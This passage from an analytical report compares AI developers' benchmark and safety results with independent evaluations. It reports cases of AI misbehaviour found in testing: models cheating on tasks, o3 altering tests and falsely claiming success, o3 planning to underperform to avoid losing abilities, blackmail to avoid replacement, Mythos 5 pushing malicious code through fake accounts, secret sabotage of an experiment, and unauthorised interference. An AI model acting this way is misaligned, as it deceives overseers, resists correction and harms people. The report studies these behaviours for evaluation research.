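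The interval implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the independent score would be higher in roughly a third of the pairs, so a few very large gaps may account for much of the average. The 194 pairs also share models and developers, so they are weaker evidence than 194 independent pairs would be.

Matching scores from different databases is hard. SPAR's *How We Built This* says that Donahue used an AI model to match names, and to judge whether two test setups were comparable when the records didn't make this clear. His own audit found 27 problems with the method. One serious problem was a bias towards the reasoning versions of models, which use more computing on each answer. If the pipeline sometimes paired a developer's best configuration with an outsider's ordinary one, the average gap would be too large.

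The project's own pages are not entirely consistent either. One presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, but the average gap is 25 times larger. For the difference between American and Chinese developers, the main page gives p = 0.29 and Donahue's summary page gives p = 0.13. Neither value is significant, so these results are not good evidence that developers in one country exaggerate more.

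The 5-point average is still the best estimate of the gap to expect between a developer's score and an outsider's on any given benchmark, but it is a poor estimate of bias because the settings often differ and nobody has adjusted for those differences.

### Gaps without a stake

Two outsiders can get very different scores from the same model. The clearest example is Meta's LLaMA-65B. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that it scored 63.7% on MMLU with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used free package. The two programs worded the prompts differently and had different ways of finding the answer in the model's reply. Neither program was Meta's, yet the 14.9-point gap amounts to an odds ratio of 1.84, not far below the twofold difference for designers of violence-risk tools.

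Switching from the worst prompt template to the best raised Mistral models' MMLU scores by up to 24.6 points. Newer models are less sensitive to the prompt on simple tests. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, an open OpenAI model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a difference that chance could explain.

Agentic tests, in which a model works through a task with tools, remain much more sensitive to the test setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Epoch found that switching the software that runs the agent could change GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A developer that built its agent software around its own model would have an advantage even if it reported every result honestly.

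How testers score the results can matter just as much. Masters and colleagues kept models' saved outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of passing and 13.3% under another. On a test of customer-service agents, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Failed runs can also distort scores. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular software packages for training and testing models, and none reported the number of crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped these failures without a visible count. OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score 66.8% on the full 500 if the missing 23 counted as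 failures, and 71.4% if it had solved all 23.

Many technical faults lower outsiders' scores in particular. Independent testers often reach an open model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or refused requests that came too quickly. If 5% of requests fail at random and count as wrong answers, a model that should score 80% gets 76%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. We should therefore expect developers to report higher scores than independent testers even if no developer had a stake in its results.

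Epoch found that hosts made more errors with newly released models and fixed many of the bugs over time. If bugs cause the gap, independent scores should rise in the months after a release while the developer's score stays the same. A gap caused by the developer picking its best run would not close this way.

Some ordinary users have also been unable to reproduce published benchmark results, according to *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face, a site where people download models. Only 12 of the threads concerned benchmark scores, so we can infer little about how often this happens.

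### Understated baselines

Weak comparisons can also exaggerate how much a model has improved on its own earlier version. Researchers often claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, has made a model better at reasoning. They measure the improvement against a baseline, the model's score before that training. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven such papers and did not find the improvements. The papers' baseline scores were much lower than those others had already reported for the same models.

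Suppose a model can score 50% before training, but a badly worded prompt or a faulty answer checker lowers its score to 40%. If it scores 52% after training, the reported gain is 12 points, but the real gain is 2. Some of the apparent gain may come from the model learning the format the checker accepts.

Researchers who run these experiments all want the trained model to do well and have little reason to improve the baseline. Understated baselines are therefore one of the more plausible examples of researchers' stake in the outcome biasing their results, although the same pattern would appear if they were merely careless with the model they found less interesting.

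### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch also produced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and the model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it.

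The odds ratio is 3.0, which happens to match the factor people quote for the Mozart labs. One test had 180 problems and the other had 290, so a difference that large can't be due to chance.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives several other explanations for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used better agent software or more computing power, and that the two had used different sets of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs its own reasoning benchmark and had tested o3 before release, said that the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, confirmed that the company had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use.

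A model's score can differ greatly depending only on how much computing it uses. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles at its low computing setting and 53% at its medium one.

OpenAI disclosed some of this. When it announced the score, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's later one. But the headline figure was the higher one, and customers never got the model that achieved it. Because OpenAI and Epoch tested different models, the 15-point difference is not a gap between developer and independent scores by the definition used here. OpenAI's stake may have influenced which number it emphasised, but there is no evidence that it distorted the measurement.

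Epoch couldn't settle the matter because it didn't know exactly what OpenAI had done. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* records that Epoch had listed much the same possible causes for an earlier discrepancy over o3-mini, a smaller model, and had added that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision of the benchmark that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. OpenAI and Epoch had both tested o3 on versions that contained these errors. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI also commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of them.

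### Llama 4 on LMArena

The April 2025 dispute over Meta's Llama 4 concerned LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had promoted a high score from a version that differed from the one it released. The blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) points out that tone, length and even emoji can win votes there without making a model more reliable, so a company can tune a version for the leaderboard.

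Accounts of Meta's reply differ. BusinessGhana's article says that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, says that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores this way, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions allegations that Meta had trained Llama 4 on paraphrased test questions, but that kind of contamination would not create a gap between Meta's scores and independent ones.

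The Llama 4 case is better evidence than the o3 case that a developer's stake affected its results, because a former insider has said that the results were manipulated. But this is one person's account, and it concerns which version Meta tested and promoted. When Epoch tested the released Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 2.8 points lower than Meta had reported. That was the largest of the seven gaps, but it was well within the range expected by chance.

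### Models tested in 2026

Recent models show the same contrast between simple tests and agentic ones. In the table, the developers' GPQA scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from a list on There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. The independent scores for those models come from labindex, which reports June 2026 runs by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Both scores for MiMo-V2-Flash come from SPAR's methodology page. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3, a later version of its benchmark, on GPT-6 Astra twice.

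| Model and test | Developer's score | Independent score | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 94.3% | 94.1% | Step-by-step reasoning; outsider tested the preview version |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | 93.6% | 93.5% | Step-by-step reasoning; outsider used the "xhigh" effort setting |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, GPQA Diamond | 83.7% | 83.5% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | Outsider used OpenAI's harness |
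| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 62.7% | Outsider used its own standard harness |

Each of the three GPQA gaps is less than half a point, the value of a single question. These examples were chosen for convenience, and the first two models score so close to the maximum that a large gap is hardly possible.

The two Astra rows are more informative because changing the harness moved the score by 37 points while the model, test and tester stayed the same. ARC Prize almost exactly reproduced OpenAI's result when it used OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's engineers therefore reported what their system could do, but a reader who wanted to compare Astra with other models needed the lower figure. Epoch similarly recommends a standard harness for comparing models and the best available one for finding out what a model can do.

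OpenAI also kept changing the scores it published with Astra. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement from September 2026. Astra's published rate of hallucination (making things up) was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% a few hours later and then 4.2% again. OpenAI's score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

The first two changes made Astra look better, and OpenAI later reversed one fully and the other partly. Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. On a health benchmark, for example, the scores of two Claude models rose by 1 to 2 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and setup, and that it made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance.

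The reversals look more like confusion than a steady effort to mislead. But going from 4.2% to 2% roughly halves the odds of a hallucination, so OpenAI's figure changed more within a day, measured in odds, than most developers' GPQA scores differ from Epoch's. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't work out how much of the change was noise.

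OpenAI's announcement also stated that each score was the highest its model reached at any effort setting. That explains part of any gap between OpenAI's scores and those of an outsider who tests at one setting, but it doesn't justify comparing OpenAI's scores with a rival's score from a single setting.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Models sometimes complete a task by breaking its rules, for instance by finding the hidden answer. A tester then has to decide whether the run counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that such runs can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI staff read the records of test runs to keep cheating from inflating the scores they publish.

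According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's cybersecurity runs. Suppose a model cheats successfully in 14 of 100 runs and solves the task honestly in 50 of the other 86. Its score is 64% if the tester counts the cheating runs as successes, 58% if the tester discards them and 50% if the tester counts them as failures.

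The choice matters far more on some measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Even the lowest estimate had an interval from 5 to 40 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

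## Are developers' safety results more reassuring than independent ones?

There is too little comparable evidence to tell. Developers and outsiders rarely run the same safety test on the same version of a model, and where they have looked at similar risks, neither side has been consistently more reassuring. They differ most clearly in which results they report.

### What developers leave out

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them entirely third-party. Annotators scored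 the detail on each topic from 0 to 3, giving 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. Only 8% of first-party reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Some developers also report less than they used to. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest. Across the industry, reporting of environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

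The two averages exaggerate the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found most third-party sources by searching for evaluations of each topic. A paper about bias naturally describes its bias results in detail. A system card that covers many other topics but omits bias gets a zero, while an outsider who never studied bias isn't counted. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the test was. And the study left out joint reports with bodies like AISI and METR, which mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons.

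Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and some of their answers suggest that having a stake in the results affects what developers report. On environmental impact, one said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Others blamed a lack of staff or good methods. That is a reasonable excuse for not reporting on privacy, which is hard to measure, but a weaker one for environmental impact, which several developers used to report. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is.

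Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every published number is right. Suppose 20% of a developer's safety results are bad, and it publishes 90% of the good results but only 30% of the bad ones. Then only 8% of the published results are bad. Repeating the published tests won't reveal the problem, because the missing results are much worse:

P(bad | unpublished) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.64

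A reader who treats a missing result as no information will therefore be too optimistic. But the calculation assumes that the developer ran the test. If nobody ran it, the missing result is not evidence of how the model would have done. One interviewee said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

Even when a developer publishes a conclusion, it can be hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies for handling severe risks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. If a company calls a risk "acceptable" without having said what would be unacceptable, no independent result can contradict it.

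### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Each also published how its own models compared.

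OpenAI (2025) described its side in detail.

| OpenAI's test | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password or phrase hidden in the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all perfect on passwords; Claude models level or slightly ahead on phrases |
| Conflicting instructions | A user pushes the model over several turns to break its instructions | Both Claude models ahead of o3 |
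| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead, mostly because of grading errors |
| Maths tutor | A user tries to talk a tutor into giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning all strong; Opus 4 with reasoning well behind Sonnet |
| Facts without web access | Questions about people and other facts | Claude models made fewer false statements but refused up to 70% of questions |
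| Scheming | 13 agent tasks that tempt the model to lie, cheat or underperform, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 best; almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic's tests covered, among other things, cooperation with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing and self-preservation. Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly by cooperating with harmful requests.

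Each company's models often did worse than a rival's on its own tests, which suggests that the companies did not simply favour themselves. Anthropic rated a rival's model above Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at sticking to its instructions. The companies also agreed on some weaknesses. VentureBeat reports that both found general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than reasoning models. Anthropic might have had a reason to exaggerate that weakness, but OpenAI did not, so this is one of the more trustworthy findings of the exercise.

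The way OpenAI built its tests makes the other comparisons harder to interpret. Its human testers found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. Two equally safe models might each fail on 5% of all possible prompts, with unrelated failures. If testers keep only the prompts that break the first model, it will fail every time and the second will fail about 5% of the time. OpenAI said Claude's good result was to be expected for this reason.

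The scheming tests had the same problem. OpenAI designed them with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and developed nearly all of them against its own smaller reasoning models. This should have given Claude an advantage, yet Claude and OpenAI's models performed about equally well. Claude might have done worse on tests that nobody had tuned against either company's models. Tests that put the developer's own models at a disadvantage in this way could hide a bias of similar size in the developer's favour.

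Grading errors made Claude look less safe in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The automatic grader often marked indirect refusals as failures, and this affected Claude's replies most. When a landlord asked how to turn away tenants for discriminatory reasons, Sonnet 4 refused and passed, while Opus 4 steered the landlord towards lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and failed. A company that checks its grader mostly on its own models' replies could easily make rivals look less safe without meaning to. OpenAI found the errors by reading the replies and chose to disclose that they accounted for most of the apparent difference.

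The exercise was also unusually friendly. Each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, so both had reasons to be generous and to compete. A company writing a system card alone doesn't face these pressures in the same form.

The main limitation for studying allegiance is that OpenAI and Anthropic each ran only their own tests. No model got scores on the same test from both its developer and the other company. The exercise therefore doesn't provide a single gap between a developer's score and an independent one, even though both companies published results for their own models.

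### Near-matches from 2025 and 2026

Several other results cover the same model and a similar risk. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) both tested Claude models for sabotage. Two of the second paper's five authors work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) analyse the same dangerous behaviour by Claude Mythos 5. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the company's own results for Muse Spark, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists findings from Apollo's tests of models by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

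| Model and risk | Developer's side | Outsider's side | Outsider's access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6: secret sabotage of research | None in 60 runs of one scenario | None in 297 scenarios | Collaboration with Anthropic; Opus 4.7 before release | None visible, but the scenarios differ |
| Claude Mythos 5: unauthorised actions against real people | 9 of 43 runs | The same 43 runs | Cyber safeguards switched off | Not comparable: one measurement, analysed twice |
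| Muse Spark: suspecting that it is being tested | 10.9% of samples on average | The highest rate Apollo had seen | Testing arranged with Meta | Outsider less reassuring, but the tests differ and the size is unknown |
| Claude Opus 4: deception and related behaviour | Worse than o3 on most of Anthropic's tests | More strategic deception than any model Apollo had studied before | An early snapshot | Not comparable: different versions and tests |
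| GPT-5: misbehaviour | OpenAI reports large improvements in flattery, hallucination and resistance to misuse | Apollo found less deception than in o3 | Before release | Not comparable: different behaviours |

The sabotage results come closest to a matched pair of developer and independent findings. UK AISI had the models act as research agents inside an AI company and complete whole tasks alone. AI graders and human reviewers found no case in which a model began to sabotage the research. In a second test, AISI started each model partway through a sabotage attempt that another model had written. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did.

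Lynch and colleagues told each model to work on a training experiment that, according to the project's records, it had already objected to. They ran the scenario 20 times per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and reporting success. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and Opus 4.7 in 2.

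The study with Anthropic authors is less reassuring about these Claude models than the government institute's headline result. A simple theory of allegiance would predict the opposite. However, Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found some, while AISI covered a broad range of situations. A search like that should find more bad behaviour whoever runs it.

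A more suspicious reader could point out that the model with the worst results in the study was a competitor's. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might have done worse on a different version. Zero cases in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The two teams are also not fully separate. Robert Kirk of AISI co-wrote both the Lynch study and Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which reports an earlier round of AISI's sabotage tests. That round used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but they can also lead both teams to miss the same problems.

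The Mythos 5 case involves no disagreement about the numbers. In July 2026, AISI gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then reran the exercise in simulation. The model often gave unsound reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

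According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Better training is the more flattering explanation for a developer, so a company's stake in the result could affect how it explains that result even when it reports the same rate as everyone else. Comparing rates would miss this.

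### Bad news that developers publish themselves

Developers publish a good deal of evidence against their own models. In the most striking example in these reports, Meta ran Muse Spark on a public benchmark in which a model manages a company's email and can protect its goal, or avoid being replaced, only through blackmail, espionage or letting someone die. Meta reported that Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of the 234 samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 51.5%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

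OpenAI has also published its own model's reasoning from cases where the model misbehaved. When o3 had to write a program to sort a million numbers in under a millisecond, which was impossible, it planned to adjust the tests and then claimed complete success. In another task, o3 reasoned that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, so it planned to answer some questions wrong on purpose.

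These disclosures show that developers don't hide every unflattering result, but they are much weaker evidence against selective reporting. A developer that publishes each bad result with a probability of 30%, as in the earlier example, has a 97% chance of publishing at least one out of ten. A completely open developer would be certain to, so seeing one embarrassing result barely helps to tell the two apart. Knowing how many bad results the developer had in total would help far more.

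Some disclosures also harm the developer less than they seem to. AISI had published its report on the Mythos 5 incident more than 11 weeks before Anthropic released its assessment, so Anthropic could no longer conceal the incident. Meta qualified its email benchmark result by pointing out that Muse Spark did not yet work as the kind of agent the benchmark describes, but it also printed the result beside two rivals' zeros, which made the figure look worse than it would have alone.

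The zeros also need cautious interpretation. Lynch and other researchers published the email scenarios in 2025, and Anthropic has since reported large improvements on the original blackmail tests. A later model might score zero because it is safer in general, or because its developer fixed the behaviour these particular scenarios test for. Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions on the old benchmark but interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs of the newer scenario. Open interference is less serious than blackmail, so the results don't conflict, but they show that a perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on a new one.

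A developer's openness about one result also can't show that it measured another well. A company could report every score openly and still understate a model's dangerous capabilities because its tests elicited them poorly.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model behave better than it would in real use, and it can create or hide a gap between developers and outsiders that has nothing to do with either side's stake. If a model recognises the test in a share a of its runs, the rate of bad behaviour that the tester observes is

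observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't detect a test and in 5% when it does. If it detects the developer's internal test 1% of the time, the developer will observe misbehaviour in 19.9% of runs. If it detects the outsider's test 60% of the time, the outsider will observe 11%. The outsider's result makes the model look safer, with a gap of −0.70 in log odds, even though both testers are honest and competent. If the developer's stake in the result had also pushed its own figure down to 11%, the two results would match and comparing them wouldn't reveal the bias.

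Meta's figures suggest that a model's awareness of being tested really does differ between tests. Meta used an AI classifier to look for signs of this awareness in Muse Spark's written reasoning. The classifier found them in an average of 17.6% of samples on public benchmarks, but in only 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly. Meta says the training data may have included information about the public tests, or the internal scenarios may have been more realistic.

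The comparison depends on only a few tests. Two versions of one deception benchmark, each with a rate of about 36%, account for much of the public average, which would be 8.6% without them. The table included only three internal tests, and they covered different behaviour, such as flattery and interpreting unclear requests. Deception scenarios may arouse suspicion whether or not they are public.

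Apollo found more awareness of being tested in Muse Spark than in any other model it had tested. The model's reasoning named Apollo and gave the safety test as the reason for choosing the good action. An outside organisation with a well-known style of testing may therefore get the more reassuring result, which would hide a developer's bias. But the developer may get the more reassuring result if it has trained its model on tasks that resemble its internal tests, because the model may recognise those more easily than an outsider's unfamiliar ones.

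Awareness distorts results only if it changes behaviour. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, and found a significant difference on three tests. In all three, the suspicious samples were better:

| Test | Suspicious samples | Other samples | Largest likely effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer when there isn't enough information | 82% | 57% | About 2 points |
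| Making things up about missing images | 14% | 32% | About 1 point |
| Following the right instructions when they conflict | 87% | 82% | Under half a point |

The last column is the difference multiplied by the share of samples in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, which was between 7% and 8.5%. This calculation is based on the assumption that suspicion caused the whole difference, but Meta warns that something else, such as the type of question, could have caused both the suspicion and the difference. The model may also suspect a test without writing that it does, in which case the true effect could be larger.

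Meta describes this in its summary as an effect on 3 of 20 evaluations. In the detailed section, it reports 3 of 10, although the table there lists nine. The model showed no awareness on some of the other tests to begin with, so those tests could not have shown an effect. The summary's figure is therefore more reassuring than the detailed analysis, where about a third of the tests were affected.

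Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models do more covert harm when researchers suppress the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they add it. Hobbhahn heads Apollo, which has a professional interest in the problem, but this kind of experiment is stronger evidence than Meta's comparison because it changes awareness directly and doesn't rely on the model's own suspicions.

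Testers can make their tests less obvious, but only up to a point. UK AISI improved the software around its sabotage tests until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in that software from real use. When asked, the models could still recognise the sabotage tests from the tasks themselves. AISI's later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had the same weakness, so its finding of no sabotage may partly reflect the models' awareness that they were being tested.

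Developers have a further advantage in measuring awareness, because they can examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal signs of awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with Meta's 10.9%, which counts any written suspicion. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing this, readers can't correct the published safety results, and outsiders who see only the model's text can't work it out.

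### Is there enough evidence for a ratio?

The published pairs can't be used to estimate how much more reassuring developers' safety results are. The only pair that counts the same kind of behaviour has zero cases on both sides. If each of the three Claude models went through AISI's 297 scenarios once, AISI found 0 cases in 891 runs, against 0 in 60 for Lynch and colleagues. With half a case added to each count, the upper limit of the odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is more than 2,000 times the lower limit. An interval that wide would be compatible with a very large bias in either direction, and the scenarios were different anyway.

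Other figures have no second measurement to compare them with. For example, *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of the model's hacking ability by Irregular, an outside security firm that had just started working with Meta. Meta's report gives a score of 0.0% on one of Irregular's benchmarks, but no separate result from Meta's own staff.

Meta's 47.7% on the email benchmark is a better starting point for a true pair of developer and independent results, because the benchmark is public and the behaviour is common enough to measure. If an outsider ran the same 234 samples on the same version of Muse Spark, the two results would give the odds ratio to within a factor of about 1.4 either way. That would be precise enough to detect a threefold difference in the odds, but a single model couldn't show whether developers' results generally differ from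 independent ones.

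## Which audit designs can tell allegiance bias from differences in skill and access?

An audit can separate allegiance bias from differences in skill and access only if it changes one thing at a time. For example, if graders who don't know whose model wrote the answers score them lower than graders who do, the problem lies in the scoring. A developer's familiarity with its own model is the hardest thing to separate from bias.

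Simply comparing a developer's figure with an outsider's cannot isolate allegiance bias, because the two evaluators may also differ in skill and access. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 2.0% of a set of dangerous requests, and an outsider finds 6.0%. The developer may have been biased, its staff may have been worse at provoking harmful answers, or the outsider may have tested a version with fewer safeguards.

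Matching figures would not settle the matter either. An outsider who could use only the public version of the model, with its filters switched on, might also find 2.0%, even if the developer's figure was much too low. In symbols,

gap = difference in bias + difference in skill + difference in access + chance

and one measured gap can't reveal four unknown quantities.

### A stepwise audit

The audit below moves from the developer's figure to the outsider's in stages. All the numbers are invented.

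| Step | What the auditor does | What stays the same | Harmful-response rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Takes the developer's published figure | | 2.0% | |
| 1. Blind rescoring | Has new graders score the developer's saved transcripts without knowing whose model wrote them | Model, prompts and answers | 2.6% | × 1.3 |
| 2. Rerun | Runs the developer's frozen protocol again, with blind scoring | Model, prompts, settings and scoring | 3.0% | × 1.15 |
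| 3. Own protocol | Designs a separate test of the same risk, with the developer's level of access and budget | Model, access, budget and scoring | 6.0% | × 2 |
| 4. Full list | Compares every test the developer ran with the tests it published | | Does not apply to a single test | |

The threefold gap is the product of the three changes (1.3 × 1.15 × 2 ≈ 3.0). Scoring and selection of runs account for a factor of at most 1.3 × 1.15, or about 1.5. That is 1.0 of the 4.0 percentage points, or about 37% of the gap on a log scale (ln 1.5 / ln 3). The remaining factor of 2 comes from the test's design and the skill of the people who ran it.

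Even the factor of 1.5 may not be due to bias. Graders make honest mistakes, and the change in the rerun could be due to chance. With 1,000 answers in each run, the difference between 2.6% and 3.0% is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7.

### Blind rescoring

Medical trials provide the best evidence that blind scoring matters. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 83 trials in which blind and unblinded assessors could be compared within the same trial. Unblinded assessors made treatments look better, exaggerating the odds ratio by about 14% (ratio of odds ratios 0.86, interval 0.81 to 0.92).

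The effect of blinding depends on how much judgement the scoring requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no difference in research that pooled objective and subjective outcomes (ratio 1.01), but a large one for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on opinion (ratio 0.64, interval 0.43 to 0.96). Blind rescoring should therefore matter most for questions such as whether an answer is harmful, and very little when a program checks whether code runs.

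A changed score shows that the developer graded leniently, but not that it did so because of its stake in the model. The auditor should also rescore transcripts that the developer graded from rival models. If a rival's harmful-response rate rises from 4.0% to 5.2%, also a factor of 1.3, the developer was lenient towards everyone. If the rival's rate stays at 4.0%, the developer was lenient only towards its own model, and allegiance becomes a much better explanation.

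AI graders need an extra check, because they may favour related models. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical model that estimates how much the choice of grader affects a score. A simpler check is to use graders from other companies. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used graders from four other model families and found no sign that its own graders favoured Claude models.

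*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that difficult questions can make a judge look biased toward its own answers when it isn't. The judge may pick its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper's remedy is to compare how often the judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

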